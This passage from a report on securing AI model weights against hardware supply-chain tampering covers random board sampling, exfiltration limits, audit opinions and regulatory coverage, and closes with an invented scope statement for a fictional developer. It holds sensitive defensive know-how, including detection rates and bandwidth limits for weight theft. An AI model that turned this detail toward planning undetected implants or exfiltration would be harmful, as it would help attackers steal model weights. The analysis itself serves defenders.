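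Random allocation after delivery, as in the earlier example of 200 racks, forces the attacker to alter more boards. Suppose a cloud company receives all 10,000 boards and then picks 500 at random for the most sensitive model. The attacker has to alter 14 boards for an even chance of reaching the model, or 59 for a 95% chance. For a 95% chance of finding an altered board, the assessor has to inspect about 1,930 boards if 14 are altered, or about 490 if 59 are.

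The company has to keep the selection secret and treat spare parts the same way. Otherwise the attacker can wait for a board to fail and alter its replacement.

Anonymous purchase is meant to keep the attacker from identifying the target. It is hard with whole AI racks, because few customers order them in large numbers and the supplier needs to know where to install and service them. It works much better for reference units. If an unrelated company buys a few trays through a reseller, someone targeting the developer has no reason to tamper with them, but the trays would still contain any change to the common design.

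Buyers can also pool their findings. Suppose ten buyers each own 10,000 boards and inspect 300 of them, and an attacker has altered 10 boards in each delivery. Each buyer has about a 26% chance of finding an altered board, but the chance that at least one of the ten buyers finds one is about 95%. The others benefit only if that buyer tells them, which its lawyers may discourage.

Pooling can also help against a targeted attack if buyers share measurements as well as discoveries. If nine buyers read the same firmware hash from a BMC model and a tenth reads a different hash for the same firmware version, the tenth has reason to investigate. Hashes reveal almost nothing about a buyer's business, so sharing them would be an easy place to start.

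### Keeping the weights in the building

None of these tests can rule out a single well-made implant. The developer should therefore assume that one server is already compromised, and design the data centre so that such a server can't send the weights out even if it can read them.

Most of the protection comes from limiting the routes out of the rack and the amount of data each can carry. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and a gateway lets out 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 200 days to transfer them. The same allowance holds about 2.5 billion tokens of text, so it needn't prevent the rack from answering users. A thief might compress the weights or hide them in ordinary answers, so the operator should set the limit close to what the service needs.

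The BMCs' management network should have no route to the outside, and one server's BMC shouldn't be able to contact another's. An implant with its own radio could bypass both networks. At one megabit per second, it would need about six months to send 2 terabytes, which gives the operator time to detect the signal if someone is looking for it. Boards and drives that leave for repair could also carry data out, so the operator should destroy them or keep them on site.

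Monitoring gives a second chance to detect the theft. Wood thinks unexpected outbound traffic is probably the easiest way to detect an implant like the one Bloomberg described, though one that stays dormant until it receives a signal would be much harder to notice. Containment does not prevent sabotage.

An assessor can test containment without the factory's help. The developer puts a large dummy file on an ordinary server, gives the assessor's team full control of that server and its BMC, and lets the team try to get the file out. If the team succeeds, the design has failed, whether or not any real server is compromised.

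The gateways could also arrive altered, but there are far fewer of them than boards. A developer that needs 20 could buy 40 through ordinary resellers, choose 20 at random for a laboratory to take apart, and install the rest. If an attacker had altered four of the 40, the laboratory would have about a 95% chance of receiving at least one. If the attacker had altered only one, the chance would be 50%, so the data should also have to pass through a second gateway from a different manufacturer.

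## Reporting what could not be examined

After months of requests and tests, an assessor will usually know a lot about some of the delivered boards and very little about the plants that built them, and the finding has to convey both. Most people will read only a sentence or two of it, probably quoted in the developer's announcement, so those sentences need the most care.

### Four statements that sound alike

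An assessor can truthfully write "We found no evidence of tampering" after taking 50 boards apart or without opening a single crate. Many readers will take the sentence to mean that nobody tampered with anything.

| Statement | What it is about | What the assessor needs to support it |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering occurred | The machines and their whole history | More evidence than an outsider can normally get |
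| We found none | The results | An honest account of the results |
| Our tests could have found it | The strength of the tests | The kind of tampering, the number of altered boards and a measured detection rate |
| We did not test for it | A gap | A list of what the assessor left out, and why |

The gap between the first two statements can be enormous. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking there is a 2% chance that someone altered exactly one of a developer's 10,000 boards. The assessor photographs 300 boards at random, with a method that catches 80% of the altered boards it examines. If there is an altered board, the chance of finding it is 300/10,000 × 0.8, or 2.4%, so the chance of missing it is 97.6%. After a clean result, the probability that an altered board exists is:

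(0.02 × 0.976) / (0.02 × 0.976 + 0.98) ≈ 1.95%

The clean result has barely changed the estimate. If the concern had been that someone altered 1,000 boards, the same 300 photographs would have all but ruled it out. A claim that the tests could have found tampering therefore means little until the assessor specifies the tampering in question, including how many boards it would affect.

A refusal to cooperate is harder to interpret than a clean test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which considers how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules, notes that inspectors could presume a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That makes sense between states that have agreed to inspections, because refusing is then unusual, but most ODMs have made no such agreement.

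Suppose 90% of honest plants would refuse an inspection, as would every plant with something to hide. If an assessor initially put the chance that a plant was hiding something at 2%, a refusal would raise it to only about 2.2%. If inspections became normal and only 10% of honest plants refused, a refusal would raise it from 2% to about 17%. For now, an assessor should record a refusal as missing evidence, include the plant's stated reason, and avoid implying guilt.

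It matters who caused the gap. The assessor lacks the evidence whether a plant refused to provide it, a forwarder had already deleted its video, or a developer never passed on the request, but only the last suggests a problem with the assessor's own client.

### How accountants handle missing evidence

Accountants have standard ways of reporting such gaps. In a SOC 2 report, the audited company describes its system and names the outside firms, called subservice organisations, whose controls it relies on to keep its promises to customers. Under the "inclusive" method, the auditor also tests those firms' controls, and each firm signs a statement about them. Under the "carve-out" method, the report names the service and lists the kinds of control the company expects the outside firm to have, but the auditor doesn't test them. Most companies choose the carve-out because a big cloud provider won't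 admit every customer's auditor.

If a developer carves out its cloud company, a customer can at least ask for the cloud company's own SOC 2 report. But a server maker will probably not appear in either report, because a company that delivered some servers two years ago is a vendor, not a subservice organisation. A subservice organisation runs controls that the service depends on during the audit period, such as guarding a data centre.

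The SOC 2 criteria expect a company to manage the risks its vendors pose. The auditor checks this by looking at the company's own process, for example whether staff completed a risk assessment for each important vendor, and doesn't visit the vendor's factory. A customer could read the report of every carved-out vendor, and of every vendor carved out of those reports, without seeing the ODM's name or learning that it was left out.

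In 2020 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that created SOC 2, introduced a report for manufacturers and distributors called SOC for Supply Chain. An ODM could commission one and show it to many customers. Few companies seem to have commissioned one, and the report's value would depend on whether the ODM let the auditor examine controls against tampering as well as those that keep deliveries on time.

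When evidence is missing for something the auditor agreed to cover, the auditor changes the opinion. The type of opinion depends on whether the matter is "material", meaning it could change a reader's decision, and whether it is also "pervasive", meaning its effects spread through the whole subject.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: acceptable except for the possible effects of the gap | Disclaimer of opinion: the auditor reaches no conclusion |
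| The auditor found a problem | Qualified opinion: acceptable except for the problem | Adverse opinion: not acceptable |

Missing factory evidence could call for a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, depending on what the developer claims. If it claims only to withstand criminal gangs, a server plant closed to the assessor is a fairly small gap, because few gangs could place an implant there. If it claims SL5, the gap is pervasive, because the attacker in that threat model has the means to alter a BMC, and an altered BMC could undermine many of the other controls the assessor examined.

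A developer that expects trouble over its hardware can avoid both opinions by excluding the hardware before the work begins. The auditor can then give a clean opinion on everything else. An assessor should agree to this only if the developer narrows its public claim to match. "SL5, excluding the hardware supply chain" is not SL5, because the level is defined by the attacker, who is free to use the supply chain.

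### Whether current reviews cover hardware suppliers

Developers' audit summaries are not much help. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise SOC 2 reports, but the public summary shows that an audit took place and does not mention server makers. Any carve-outs would be in the full text, which customers normally have to accept confidentiality terms to read.

Developers' security commitments occasionally go further. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, called for using only trusted code and hardware, and listed hardware procurement among the measures the company expected to need. But the security standard containing this commitment did not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and these are the attackers most likely to tamper with a server. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security recommendations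 on RAND's levels, so it covers hardware suppliers only by reference to those levels.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The auditors' task comes from the accord that the six companies signed at the White House in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they are to assess whether the companies' internal controls work. Those controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. The article doesn't mention hardware suppliers or the theft of weights. Although Nvidia signed, the accord covers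 companies as trainers and deployers of models, not as sellers of chips.

The companies could still cover hardware in their own documents. Stan lists a roadmap for technical safety controls among the items due by 31 December, with minimum internal standards to follow a month later. If either document said where the servers came from, the auditor would have something to check.

Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, required each framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised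 modification or transfer, but it didn't mention hardware suppliers. The auditor would therefore examine the servers only if the developer's framework discussed them, which gives a cautious developer a reason to leave them out.

That version of the bill also entitled the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. This would cover the developer's purchase contracts, but a developer can't hand over repair logs that an ODM has never given it. More usefully, the bill required the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to describe the method used and the information reviewed. An auditor who saw no evidence from a factory could say so in that description.

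The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. In its security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories promise adequate protection for their models and "their physical infrastructure along the entire model lifecycle". Each must also name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and "other expected threat actors". A developer could therefore argue that it need not plan for a hostile state.

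The code's required measures, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, don't mention hardware suppliers either. The closest measures are regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised devices and the use of attested hardware that protects weights while a model runs. A guard looking for an unfamiliar box plugged into a rack would not notice an extra part under a cooling plate. Developers need regular outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and they largely decide for themselves whether it is.

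The SL5 draft covers hardware suppliers, but it is voluntary and doesn't set up an outside body to check them. Thiergart and colleagues make the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager the accreditation authority for the buildings that house the servers.

| Review or commitment | Are hardware suppliers in scope? |
|---|---|
| SOC 2 reports | Out of scope, apart from the buyer's own checks on vendors |
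| Anthropic's 2024 policy | In scope, but not against states that target the company |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Only by reference to RAND |
| White House accord | Unmentioned in published accounts |
| Illinois audits | Unmentioned in the earlier bill, but in scope if the developer's framework covers them |
| EU code of practice | Unmentioned |
| SL5 draft | In scope, with no outside body to check |

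### A one-page scope statement

Because these reviews omit so much, an assessor should put the limits of the work on a single page that can be attached to the finding. The developer below, Ellerby AI, and its suppliers' replies are invented.

> Ellerby AI claims that its hardware meets SL5. We assessed whether anyone tampered with its 10,000 accelerator boards before delivery. One ODM built 6,000 of them at Plant A in Taiwan and 4,000 at Plant B in Texas. We worked from 1 September to 27 November 2026. We did not assess power, cooling or network equipment.

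| Evidence holder | Request | Reply | Substitute test | Confidence left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellerby AI | Asset register, boards to test | Complete | None needed | High that we tested the right boards |
| ODM, Plant A | Visit, inspection images, repair logs | Refused, citing other customers' secrets | Photographs of 240 boards | Moderate against added parts on many boards, almost none against one altered board |
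| ODM, Plant B | The same | Two-day visit, all repair logs, images of 2,500 boards | Photographs of 60 boards | Moderate against added parts, if the plant's images are genuine |
| Bare-board maker, China | Electrical test results, through the ODM | No answer | CT scans of four boards | Low |
| Owner of the BMC firmware | Hashes, and a repeat build by an outsider | Hashes only | Direct reading of 50 memory chips | Moderate against changes after release, none against earlier ones |
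| Accelerator maker | List of genuine keys, chip design file | Keys only | Attestation of all 10,000 boards | High that the chips hold genuine keys, none about altered circuits |
| Forwarder and truckers | Seal logs, location traces, video | Logs and traces, but video already deleted | Laboratory examination of 20 seals | Low |
| US government | Any knowledge of tampering | Would not comment | None available | Unchanged |

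> We found no sign of tampering. In a trial, our photographs revealed an added part on 16 of 20 boards that we had altered ourselves. At that rate, we would have had an 86% chance of finding at least one altered board if someone had added a visible part to 60 of Plant A's boards, and a 3% chance if they had altered a single board. We did not test for changes inside chips or to the board's master design. We give no opinion on whether anyone tampered with these boards before delivery, or on whether the hardware meets SL5. In a separate test, our team controlled one server for three weeks and could not get a dummy file out of the data centre. This statement does not cover boards that Ellerby installs after 27 November 2026.

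Plant B supplied its own images, so the assessor mostly photographed Plant A's boards, which needed more of the substitute testing. Drawing all 300 boards from Plant B because its paperwork was in better order would have revealed nothing about the other 6,000.

The 86% may be too high. Finding 16 of 20 altered boards is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 56%, which would reduce the 86% to about 75%. The implants in the trial also reflected the assessor's assumptions about what an implant would look like, and a state's engineers would probably hide theirs better.

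The page has no overall score because an average would hide the rows where the confidence is "none". It gives a disclaimer rather than a qualified opinion because the gaps affect every board and the SL5 attacker could exploit any of them. The same evidence might support a qualified opinion on a more modest claim, such as that Ellerby's boards are safe from criminal gangs. The successful containment test would make that opinion easier to give, though the test applies only to theft, not sabotage.

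Ellerby's press office will want to quote "We found no sign of tampering" without the disclaimer, so the assessor's contract should forbid that. Illinois law might also help. The earlier bill banned materially misleading statements about how a developer implements its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. DLA Piper puts the maximum penalties under the signed law at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat.

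### Whether to publish the gaps

Many people who rely on a developer's security claim have no right to see the full assessment. They include small customers and other developers whose servers come from the same plants. If three assessors each publish that the same ODM turns visitors away, their clients can raise it together when they next negotiate contracts. Publication also makes it harder for a developer to seek out an assessor who won't look closely, because a finding with no list of gaps would start to look odd.

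Thiergart and colleagues provide a precedent for this candour. They describe weaknesses in commercial accelerators and list the problems they have not solved, saying that they value transparency about genuine uncertainty. However, the weaknesses they describe are general, whereas an assessor's list concerns one developer's machines.

The case against publishing is strongest for details of how the boards were examined. A state capable of an SL5 operation probably already knows that a certain ODM refuses visitors. It is less likely to know that the assessor photographed 300 boards but scanned only four, or that the photographs missed one in five added parts. It could use that information to choose an implant that the next assessor's tests would miss. Weaker attackers, who can't discover these things themselves, would gain even more.

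Suppliers may also cooperate less. Plant B let the assessor in, but it may be less willing to do so again if a headline focuses on the 1,500 boards with no images. Readers could mistake Plant A's refusal for an admission of tampering. A supplier in China might face legal trouble at home if a published report showed that it had answered the assessor at all.

A confidential annex is a sensible compromise. The public page would give the opinion, the kinds of tampering nobody tested for, and the number of suppliers that refused. The annex would hold the suppliers' names, serial numbers, sample sizes and detection rates. Any fact that would change a reader's view of the opinion should be on the public page. Ellerby could reasonably keep Plant A's identity secret, but not the fact that the plant that makes 60% of its boards had refused a visit.

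Illinois has one approach to handling the confidential part. According to DLA Piper, a developer can redact its published audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. But the developer chooses the redactions, and no state body has an explicit right to read the unredacted report. An assessor using this approach should at least sign a statement that the redactions don't alter the conclusion.

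The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* is stronger on this point. Under it, developers give the AI Office unredacted reports on each model, except where national security law requires redactions. They include any outside security reviews as far as confidentiality agreements permit, and the reviewers keep control over publishing their own findings. An assessor who wants the annex to reach the AI Office should therefore make sure supplier agreements allow it.

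The annex lists untested boards, which would make it worth stealing, so whoever receives it has to guard it. The assessor's laptop may be an easier target than the developer's data centre. It would be safest to keep the annex offline, identify plants and boards by codes, and store the key separately. Once Ellerby has retired the boards, the assessor could publish most of the annex, leaving out any tests still in use and any names that could put a supplier's staff at risk.
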